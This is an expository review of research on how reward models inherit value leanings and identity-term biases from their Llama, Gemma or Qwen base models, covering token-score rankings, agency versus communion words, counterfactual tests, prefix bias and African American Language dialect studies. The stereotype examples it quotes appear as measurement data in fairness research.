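Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts preference training with what that model learned from its pretraining data. To find out how much of this remains after preference training, researchers have compared reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models, with ones built on Gemma, Google's equivalent.

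### Starting from existing representations

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, use the term "head" for the scoring layer that replaces the base model's output layer. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the layers below the head produce a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, the model's internal representation of the text. In the simplest case the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

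$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y).$$

The weights $w$ start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. The base model's influence enters through $h$. This is easiest to see if the developer trains only the head and starts it at zero. Under the usual training loss, each preference pair then moves $w$ toward the representation of the chosen response and away from that of the rejected one. After training, a new response scores

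$$r(x,y) = \sum_i c_i\,\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big)\cdot h(x,y),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ represent the chosen and rejected responses in pair $i$, and $c_i$ is a positive number that is larger for pairs the model had ranked badly. A response scores well if the base model represents it much like the chosen responses, and badly if it represents it much like the rejected ones.

Suppose annotators chose polite answers over insults in many pairs, and no pair in the data mentions gay people. In one base model, the representation of "Some people are gay" overlaps by 0.5 with the insults and by 0.2 with the polite answers, so each pair lowers the sentence's score by $0.3c_i$. In a second base model, both overlaps are 0.2, so the same pairs leave the score unchanged. Only the first reward model has a spurious penalty, even though both learned from the same annotator choices. A data filter could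 contribute to this penalty if it changed the overlaps.

Developers usually train the layers below the head too, which lets the representations change. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this on an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using 400,000 preference pairs. When they froze the base model and trained only the head, the reward model matched 63.8% of held-out preferences. Training the whole model raised this to 72.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the existing representations accounted for more than 60% of the improvement over guessing. With only 40,000 pairs, the frozen version did just as well (63.9%), while the fully trained one fell to 68.8%. More preference data evidently helps by changing the representations, which could also remove an inherited lean.

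Reward models inherit abilities in the same way. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different base models, preference data and settings. Those built on the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model that is strong at mathematics, judged math answers better than those built on Llama models ten times as large. Reward models built on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B also did better than one built on the version that was only pretrained. A reward model can therefore inherit abilities from its base model's instruction tuning as well as from the pretraining corpus.

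### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a direct way to look for inherited leanings, which they call exhaustive token search. It has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt that a single word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Take one token from the reward model's vocabulary and treat it as the entire response.
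3. Record the score, and repeat for every other token, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2.
4. Sort the tokens by score and compare the order across reward models.

The comparison uses ranks because the ten reward models in the study score on different scales. One gave tokens an average score of −30.4 and another gave them 0.03. The search covers every one-token response, so the results do not depend on which answers the researchers chose to try. Covering every two-token response would require over 16 billion scores for a Llama model, so for longer answers the researchers used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It found similar themes.

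The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "freedom" highest. But the Llama-based model favored "freedom" only slightly, scoring it 3.36 compared with 3.25 for "LOVE", the highest-scoring variant of "love". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference predicts that a judge would choose "freedom" about 53% of the time.

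Across all ten models, the choice of base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. When the researchers added developer, model size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, which ranks reward models by accuracy, leaderboard position explained most of the variation, and the base model's contribution was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all six Llama-based ones were between tenth and twentieth.

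### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues followed this up in 2026 by systematically testing the same ten reward models with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two broad kinds of human concern. Agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "capability", relate to a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "friends" and "relationships", relate to bonds with others.

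The study used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of requesting a one-word answer. Ten models ranked 263 dictionary words on every prompt, which gave about 142,000 rankings. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed.

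The reversal is important because a reward model might simply give high scores to certain words whatever the question. A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, shows that this happens:

| Words about | Ranked higher as the best thing by | Ranked higher as the worst thing by |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Communion | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
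| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | no clear difference |

The first three rows look like differences in values. But words about authority, loyalty and sanctity scored higher in one family whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which suggests a leaning toward the words themselves. Either kind of leaning could cause a reward model to wrongly penalize harmless mentions of a group, so a test for this penalty should vary the question as well as the word.

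The agency and communion differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the family that favors a category is higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. Llama-based models leaned toward agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, on average 3.67 and 2.33, while those of Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

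### The same split in the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should also appear in the language models they were built on. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 82 nouns from the dictionary as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same difference as the reward models, including the reversal for negative prompts, and so did the purely pretrained versions. This is the study's best evidence that the difference dates from pretraining, since the pretrained versions had not gone through instruction tuning or preference training.

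The researchers also compared the two language models without relying on a dictionary. They started from the formula for an aligned policy $\pi_r$, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$ and divides by $Z_x$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect their order. The formula also works for two models that have nothing to do with each other, provided neither gives zero probability to something the other could write. With Gemma as $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and Llama as $\pi_r$, the result is an implicit reward, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama if someone trained Gemma on it. Nobody did this. The implicit reward is a way of describing the difference between the two models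 in the same terms as a reward model. (The paper writes $\beta$ where this derivation gives $1/\beta$, which changes only the scale.)

A plain log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives a stray code fragment a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-9}$. The log-ratio is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which is enormous, although neither model would ever write the fragment. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's, the mixture-weighted score is

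$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p).$$

The code fragment now scores about 0.000000003. For "Freedom", the published score is 0.504. The paper does not list the underlying probabilities, but 4% for Gemma and 40% for Llama would come very close:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.04 + 0.40)\times \ln 10 = 0.22 \times 2.30 \approx 0.51.$$

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the highest mixture-weighted scores.

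In the comparison of Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" the second lowest, at −0.386. The comparison covered the full vocabulary, so these results do not depend on anyone's choice of words. But the largest single difference between the two models was in formatting, since the asterisks that begin bold text had the lowest score, −0.506. The split between agency and communion was also imperfect, because "Friend", a communion word, had the sixth-highest score on Llama's side.

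The pattern held for larger models. Christian and colleagues compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations. The gap grew with Gemma's size. With Llama 3.2 3B held constant, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 against the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 0.83 against the 9-billion and 1.29 against the 27-billion. Since Llama's probability for "Freedom" did not change, Gemma's must have fallen. If Llama's was 40%, Gemma's fell from about 4% to 0.7% and then to 0.06%. Larger models may simply put more probability on their first answer, "Love", which leaves less for every other word, so the fall may not reflect a stronger leaning toward communion.

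### Training on identical preference data

The ten existing reward models differed in developer, size and preference data as well as in their base models. To remove the other differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same settings, making two passes over the same preference pairs. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset. Another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

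Each Skywork run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint was used to rank the dictionary words. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The preference data therefore moved both models toward each other but did not close the gap. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

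When the researchers varied the amount of data, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more pairs, and the source of the pairs made little difference. They conclude that it took around 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. If the trend continued, a reward model trained on far more data, such as Skywork-Reward-V2 with its 26 million pairs, would retain little of this particular lean.

Another result suggests that more data may not always be enough. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the reward model built on it favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its distance from the others did not shrink during the Skywork run, may have grown, and remained after 106,000 pairs. Preference data that reduces an inherited lean with one base model can therefore fail to reduce it with another.

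Second, Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs and then on the Skywork data. Unusually, Yang and colleagues kept the base model's output layer next to the scoring head and trained the two together, so that the shared representations would remain good enough to generate text. As intended, this helped the reward model judge unfamiliar material, raising accuracy on one such test from 73.4% to 79.8%. But a method that keeps representations close to the base model's should also preserve the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the gap, but say only a more targeted experiment could confirm it.

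Their own training method may also have preserved the leanings, because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. Updating every weight might have narrowed the gap further with the same number of pairs. They also fixed the random seeds to make the runs reproducible, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary by chance. The gap did appear with both datasets, which is reassuring.

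Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in policies. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two feedback datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then asked the models what a person would say in awkward situations, such as when a friend wants an opinion on a bad cake, and estimated how strongly the answers favored information over kindness. Qwen's answers favored information more than Llama's with both datasets and both methods. The choice of dataset shifted both models but did not close the gap between them, although on one of four measures PPO brought all the models to about the same value. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so differences between Qwen and Llama policies trained on the same dataset most likely came from the language models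 they started from.

### Common and rare words

The love-and-freedom results don't show how a filter would have to change a corpus to alter a reward model's scores. One possibility, based on another finding from 2025, is that it would have to change how often words occur. Christian and colleagues compared each word's reward score with its frequency in written and spoken English, and found that more common words tended to score higher.

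Positive words are also more common than negative ones, which could explain this without any effect of frequency. For a prompt about the best thing, a positive word deserves a high score, and it will usually be a common word. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis while controlling for each word's emotional tone. The table gives the number of reward models, out of ten, in which more common words scored significantly higher:

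| Prompt asks for | Before controlling for tone | After controlling for tone |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| the worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The drop in the first two rows suggests that tone accounted for much of the effect there. The drop may also reflect a smaller sample, if the adjusted analysis could use only words with a rating for tone. The third row is stronger evidence for an effect of frequency. When the prompt asks for the worst thing, common positive words are bad answers, so tone should hide a frequency effect rather than create one, and the effect remained in eight models after controlling for tone. Still, "best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing here, and a robust effect should not depend so much on which word the prompt uses.

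Christian and colleagues suggest that the base model's sense of which words are common may leak into the reward. If it does, filtering could lower a word's score just by making it rarer. Suppose a word's score rises by $b$ for each unit of the natural logarithm of its frequency in the corpus. If a filter removes a fraction $r_g$ of a group's terms and a fraction $r_o$ of the terms they are compared with, the reward gap changes by

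$$b\,\ln\frac{1-r_g}{1-r_o}.$$

If the words typical of AAL fell in proportion to the documents labeled AAL, the document counts give a rough size for the effect. C4's blocklist multiplied the share of documents labeled AAL by about 0.68, which would change the gap by $-0.39b$. A word ten times rarer than another would score $2.3b$ lower, about six times the blocklist's effect, so the blocklist's effect would probably be hard to notice. The educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu kept about one in 800 documents labeled AAL and one in 27 overall, which gives a change of about $-3.4b$. These figures share all the problems of the dialect estimator, but they suggest that a strict quality filter could matter much more than a blocklist through its effect on word frequency.

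The finding does not establish this conclusion, for several reasons. The word frequencies are for English in general, and nobody has compared the scores with word counts in the corpus a base model learned from. Common words may also appear more often in the responses that annotators choose, in which case the effect would come from the preference data. There are also exceptions, such as "sonder", a word coined in 2012 that was among the highest-scoring tokens for one Gemma-based model. Filtering can also make a word's remaining contexts more positive, which could raise its score even as the word becomes rarer. Christian and colleagues propose a different cause for the low scores of some minority-group names, which is that those names appear too often in rejected responses.

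A test on full-length responses found only a weak link between probability and reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 chatbot responses with five reward models, including the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2. They also measured how probable each response was under each of ten language models, minus the typical value for the other nine. The subtraction removes most of the effect of common wording, so the correlation with reward measures a lean toward or against a particular model's style. The average strength of this correlation was about 0.1 for every reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up such styles from preference data, much of which language models wrote. The result is therefore compatible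 with reward models inheriting leanings from their base models, but does not directly support it.

### What separates Llama from Gemma

The controlled runs show that reward models with the same preference data and settings can score the same words differently because of their base models. The runs don't isolate the effect of data filtering, because Llama and Gemma come from different companies and also differ in size, vocabulary and the sources of their training text. Any of these differences, or the filtering, could have produced the lean toward "Freedom" or "Love".

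The reward models in the controlled runs also started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, which had learned from each company's example answers and feedback. The split in the purely pretrained models shows that instruction tuning did not create the lean, though the tuning may have strengthened or weakened it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train reward models from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions on identical preference data, then compare the gaps between Llama and Gemma.

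Christian and colleagues wrote in 2026 that their findings have significant implications for data filtering, which they think probably shapes a model's moral intuitions more than people had recognized. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it by varying a filter. They also did not measure spurious penalties, such as a lower score for "Some people are gay" than for an equally harmless sentence. Such a penalty would be an error, whereas a reward model can rank love above freedom, or the reverse, without making one, because there is no correct answer to which is the greatest thing. A lean between two sets of admired values does not show that a lean against a group would pass from base model to reward model with the same strength.

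To study where biases originate, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. This supports the view that later training often leaves a base model's tendencies in place, but the two bases again differed in much more than their filters. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora, which would isolate the effect of the data, but rejected this as costly and unrealistic. That objection is weaker for small models, since Longpre and colleagues had already pretrained 28 of them on differently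 filtered text.

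## Identity terms in reward models

In 2025, Christian and colleagues ran an exhaustive token search on ten reward models and found possible penalties on identity terms. Some of the lowest-scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" were names of minority groups.

### Group names at the bottom of the rankings

In a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B, "homosexuals" scored −11.31, the second-lowest score in the vocabulary after a piece of programming code. The same developer's reward model built on Gemma 2 2B gave "blacks" −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. Each word scored about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token in its model. The low scores for identity terms are clearest in these two of the ten models, because the published lists for the other eight mostly contain crimes, slurs, code and political terms, with hardly any neutral names for racial, religious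 or sexual groups.

Christian and colleagues also searched for the two-token answers that the Gemma-based model scored lowest. For both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt, the search found "Jews" next to a fragment of programming vocabulary. They then added each token's score as the best thing ever to its score as the worst thing ever. Among the tokens that Llama and Gemma share, "Jews" had the lowest total in this model, followed by "Africans", "jewish", "Asians" and "blacks".

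To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which to rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million such choices covering 7,530 items. The researchers had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, in the top 3% of items, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591st, in the bottom eighth.

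### Reading the low scores

Any group name is a strange answer to a question about the greatest or worst thing ever. A reward model should give "Jews" a very low score as the worst thing ever, and it could reasonably give any group a low score as the greatest. Some of the evidence fits a general rule of scoring group names low. "Germans", "whites" and "Whites" are also among the 20 or so tokens with the lowest total scores in the Gemma-based model, as is "Republicans" in the Llama-based model.

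A general tendency to score group names low doesn't explain every result. In the Gemma-based model, "blacks" has a lower total than "whites", and "Blacks" a lower one than "Whites". The Llama-based model's list includes "gays", "lesbians", "Muslims", "Mexicans" and "Jews" but no ethnic or sexual majority. That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking excludes any word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. The models probably score group names low in general and the names of minority groups lower still, but the published lists give only the order of the words, so the size of the extra penalty is unknown.

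Many people find the nouns "blacks" and "homosexuals" derogatory, and annotators may have rejected answers containing them for that reason. A reward model that had learned this would score "blacks" low without penalizing "Black people".

The website comparison avoids this problem, since it used the phrase "Black people", but it has others. Visitors saw pictures and compared two items at a time. Someone who ranks "Black people" above "Sliced bread" is judging the worth of people, and would be unlikely to give "Black people" as the answer to the question the models received. Nobody knows how representative the site's 12,515 users are, and some items had only six comparisons while others had thousands. The models' rankings also differed from the visitors' on many items unrelated to social groups. "Human sexual activity" fell from 45th to 5,913th, and "Electronics" from 78th to 3,966th. A large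 drop alone therefore doesn't show bias against Black people, and a better check would be whether "White people" drops as far.

Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores come from preference data meant to make models harmless, in which group names may appear too often in rejected answers. They tested neither this explanation nor the effect of pretraining filters. One of their side results seems to favor their explanation but doesn't settle the question. In the probabilities that Gemma language models assign to the same one-word answers, the least probable for "best" and "worst" combined were code and fragments of foreign words that no one would give as an answer, rather than taboo words or group names. A group name could be improbable compared with similar words and still rank far above those.

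The two reward models with the most striking results were trained on the same preference data, but they scored different groups lowest. Something other than the preference data must have contributed to that difference, and the base model is an obvious candidate.

### A counterfactual pair, worked through

A sound test puts the identity term in an ordinary answer. Suppose a user asks for the first sentence of a story about a couple moving house, and a reward model scores four candidates (the scores here are invented):

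| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Sam and his wife packed the last box. | 2.0 |
| Sam and his husband packed the last box. | 1.2 |
| Ana and her husband packed the last box. | 1.7 |
| Ana and her wife packed the last box. | 1.5 |

The request leaves the couple open, so all four sentences satisfy it equally well. With only the first two, a researcher would report a reward gap of −0.8 for the gay couple. But those sentences also differ in another way, because one contains "husband" and the other "wife", and the model might simply score "wife" higher. The sentences about Ana reverse the words, and there the gap is −0.2. Averaging the two gaps cancels any general preference for one word:

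$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.2 - 2.0) + (1.5 - 1.7)\big] = -0.5.$$

Of the 0.8 gap in Sam's case, 0.5 is a penalty for a same-sex couple and 0.3 comes from a higher score for the word "wife". Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −0.5 means a 38% chance that a judge would prefer the sentence about the same-sex couple, compared with 31% for the uncorrected gap of −0.8.

One set of sentences is weak evidence, so the researcher would need many stories. The researcher would also need some swaps unrelated to identity, such as "box" for "bag". If those often change the score by 0.5 as well, the model's scores are merely erratic. Human readers should confirm that the versions are equally good. A gap might also arise because "his husband" is rarer in text than "his wife". The penalty would still be spurious, since rarity does not make the sentence worse, but it would suggest a cause other than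 hostile associations.

Producing such pairs automatically takes care. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote rules that swap "black" with "white" and male words with female ones. The rules have to leave "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged, and use the neighboring words to determine whether "her" becomes "him" or "his". The researchers also had a language model sort their prompts by whether the group should affect the answer. The group should not affect cooking instructions, for example, but must affect a list of notable female filmmakers. They accept either approach for advice before a blind date.

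### "I am a woman" at the start of an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used a simpler swap on full-length answers. They put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of a response and left the rest unchanged. They measured two things:

- How often the reward model prefers a response with one statement to the identical response with another. An unbiased model would average 50%.
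- How much accuracy changes when the better response carries one statement and the worse response carries another.

The researchers trained their own reward models from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of the preference data came from four Reddit forums, with roughly 10,000 examples from each, where upvotes determined which of two comments counted as better. They also used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which language models wrote the responses.

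The table gives the results for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum. Its accuracy was 79.1% without any statements.

| Statement A | Statement B | Identical answers: A preferred | Accuracy with A on the worse answer, B on the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | none | 98.8% | 61.1% |
| man | none | 93.0% | 75.4% |
| woman | man | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| black | none | 99.4% | 63.9% |
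| Hispanic | none | 94.7% | 67.4% |
| white | none | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| black | white | 79.4% | 68.8% |
| Hispanic | white | 73.4% | 69.8% |

The third column exaggerates the effect. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in score decides the comparison, so 98.8% shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one. The last column is a better measure of size because the statement has to outweigh a real difference in quality. The fall in accuracy from 79.1% to 61.1% is still serious, and for one combination on a human resources forum, accuracy dropped to 47.1%, which is worse than guessing.

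On the Reddit data, the reward models favored "I am a woman" over "I am a man" and usually favored "I am black" over "I am white", the opposite of what the low scores for "blacks" would suggest. They also favored every such statement over no statement. People on Reddit often say who they are before giving advice, and the models may have learned that such openings tend to get upvotes.

The pattern was different on Anthropic's data. For gender, answers with no identity statement scored highest, and "I am a woman" scored as high as or higher than "I am a man". The results for race were noisier, but answers with no statement and those with "I am white" scored about the same, followed by "I am Hispanic" and then "I am black". A judge could fairly reject a chatbot's answer that begins with either "I am white" or "I am black" because both claims are false, so falsity cannot explain why the first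 scored higher.

These results only partly support the harmlessness explanation. The order of the racial statements fits it, but the statements affected accuracy much less in models trained only on the harmlessness portion than in those trained on the full dataset. If harmlessness data were the main source of penalties on group names, a larger effect in the harmlessness-only models would be more expected. However, describing oneself with an identity term is a different use of the term from mentioning other people.

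To fix this, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training example, put random pairs of statements in front of the responses, and kept the original choice as the label, so the statements carried no information about which response was better. In the model built on Llama 2 7B, this greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy with little loss in ordinary performance. Training with racial statements also reduced the effect of gender statements, and vice versa, though less than training on the matching kind did. The retrained model scored answers with "I am a woman" and "I am a man" about equally, but it scored answers with neither statement higher.

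### The same answer for different users

An identity term can also appear in the user's prompt. Demir and colleagues took prompts for which race or gender should not matter and scored the same response twice, changing only the group in the prompt. The reward model, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3 8B, scored a response 0.243 higher on average when the prompt contained "white" instead of "black", and 0.236 higher when it contained "male" instead of "female". The response scored higher with "white" in 69.0% of the race comparisons and with "male" in 73.8% of the gender comparisons.

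Most of this difference has no effect on training. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. Common reinforcement learning methods also compare answers within a prompt, so a reward model that scores every answer to a Black user 0.24 lower would still train the policy to give that user the same answers.

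The harmful part of the effect is a bonus for a response scored under the prompt it was written for. This bonus is smaller than the constant, but it can change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, so it can teach the policy to treat users differently. Responses that a language model wrote for a "white" prompt gained 0.331 from having "white" in the prompt, while responses written for a "black" prompt gained only 0.153. The average of the two is the constant, about 0.24, and half the difference is the bonus, about 0.09. For gender, the bonus was 0.15. None of the responses in this comparison contained the words that the swapping rules change, so the bonus must come from something else in them, such as tone or assumptions about the user.

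### Stereotype and fairness benchmarks

Other researchers have adapted existing tests of language models to reward models. StereoSet pairs a context such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East" with a stereotypical continuation (he is probably a terrorist) and an anti-stereotypical one (he is a pacifist). Both continuations concern the same man, so the test measures which description of a group the reward model scores higher, not whether mentioning the group lowers the score.

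Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran StereoSet on 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models. Of those 16, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none favored the opposite. On race, seven favored stereotypes and seven avoided them. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model looked neutral overall, choosing the anti-stereotypical continuation in 49% of all pairs, but its rates were 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Results also depended on the test. The reward model ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced when only the pronoun in a sentence changed, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models the researchers examined closely.

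Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found stereotypes in seven older reward models, though the stereotypes they favored varied by model. The models were more consistent in whose survey answers their scores matched best, which were those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. This opinion bias doesn't show how the models score the names of groups. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that reward models for images score closely matched pictures differently by race and gender.

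*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses academic fields as its "demographic groups". Eight reward models scored 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics, treating each abstract as the answer to a request to write one for that title. Average scores differed significantly between fields in every model. These results provide little evidence about identity terms. The prompts differ between groups, and a reward model can add a constant to all scores for a given prompt, which could produce these differences. Abstracts in different fields may also differ in clarity or length.

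Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest. They base this on the largest difference between fields' average scores, divided by the overall average. This measure is unreliable for reward scores because adding a constant to every score changes it without changing how the model ranks answers. If two fields average 1 and 2, the result is 67%, but adding 10 to every score lowers it to 9%. Adding a constant doesn't affect their other statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them. By that statistic, the top-ranked reward model on the RewardBench leaderboard had the second-largest differences of the eight models.

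### Base model or preference data?

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the source of identity bias. Before any preference training, they showed the language models two copies of a response with different identity statements and asked which was better. The models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favored "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B favored the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models built on these language models had similar preferences, ranking "black" above the other racial statements and "woman" above "man". Training on Anthropic's data produced a different pattern, again shared across models.

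The reward models' preferences followed the dataset. If the base models had been the main source of this bias, the reward models should have kept their separate leanings. The result is strong evidence that preference data was the main source, and it counts against pretraining filters as the explanation. About 10,000 preference examples were enough to override the direction of any leanings that filtering had left in the base models.

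That seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments on inheritance, in which Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed after training on far more pairs. But those experiments compared how highly the models ranked words like "freedom" and "love", while Kumar and colleagues mainly compared which statement won. Suppose one reward model adds 3 points for "I am a woman" and another adds 0.5. Both will score the statement higher almost every time, so they appear to have converged even though one effect is six times as large. The language models' direct answers may also be a poor measure of what a reward model inherits, because the scoring layer uses internal representations, not the model's stated choice between two responses.

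The preference data probably also contained more information about how to score statements about the writer than about how to score group names. Reddit comments often begin with a statement about the writer, so training could directly reward or punish such openings. A group name that seldom appears in the preference pairs gets no such correction, so its score depends more on how the base model represents it. If so, inherited penalties would be most likely for rarely mentioned groups, though none of these studies tested that.

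The base model may also affect the StereoSet results. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but the relationship disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models from the same base family. They conclude that the family predicts avoidance better than the benchmark score does. Models in a family often share preference data and release dates as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Family was much less predictive for gender. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model and ArmoRM both start from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, but when only the pronoun changed, Skywork's model scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs and ArmoRM did so in 51%.

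## Dialect in reward models

The effect of dialect is harder to isolate than the effect of an identity term, because rewriting an answer in another dialect changes its grammar, and often its spelling, throughout, while an identity term can be tested by changing one word. The two main studies of AAL in reward models reached different results, partly because one changed the dialect of the responses and the other that of the prompts.

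### Seventeen reward models on translated answers

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) started from RewardBench, in which each test item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They dropped the items containing code and translated all three texts in the remaining 1,843 items into AAL with two sets of rules. Ten rules from a tool called VALUE change the grammar, for example by leaving out "is". Three AAL speakers had checked these rules on sample sentences and found each one acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Ten more rules, from PhonATe, respell words to suggest their pronunciation, such as "wiff" for "with". AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

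The researchers tested 17 reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve had an ordinary scoring layer. The other five were language models trained with DPO, which can score a response by the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before.

All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better response when the texts were in African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points and were statistically significant for 12 models. One of the two worst-affected models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, fell from 82% to 75%.

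Both responses in each comparison were in AAL, so this result does not measure a preference for SAE. A reward model that took one point off every AAL response would still rank them in the same order. Something must have lowered the scores of the better responses more than those of the worse ones, and the published failures suggest that translation may have done so by altering the better responses more. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and a reward model correctly scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234" when both were in SAE. The translated refusal had lost several verbs and mentioned "deh owner of deh device", while "1234" was unchanged, and the model scored "1234" higher. The worse response is very short in four of the eight examples that Mire and colleagues print.

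Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.1 for every altered word. A refusal that scored 3.0 and has 20 altered words drops to 1.0, while "1234" keeps its score of 1.5 and now ranks higher. The loss of accuracy would then be a side effect of a penalty on the altered text. Eight selected examples cannot show how often this happened, but it would help to compare the loss on pairs whose responses are similar in length with the loss on the other pairs.

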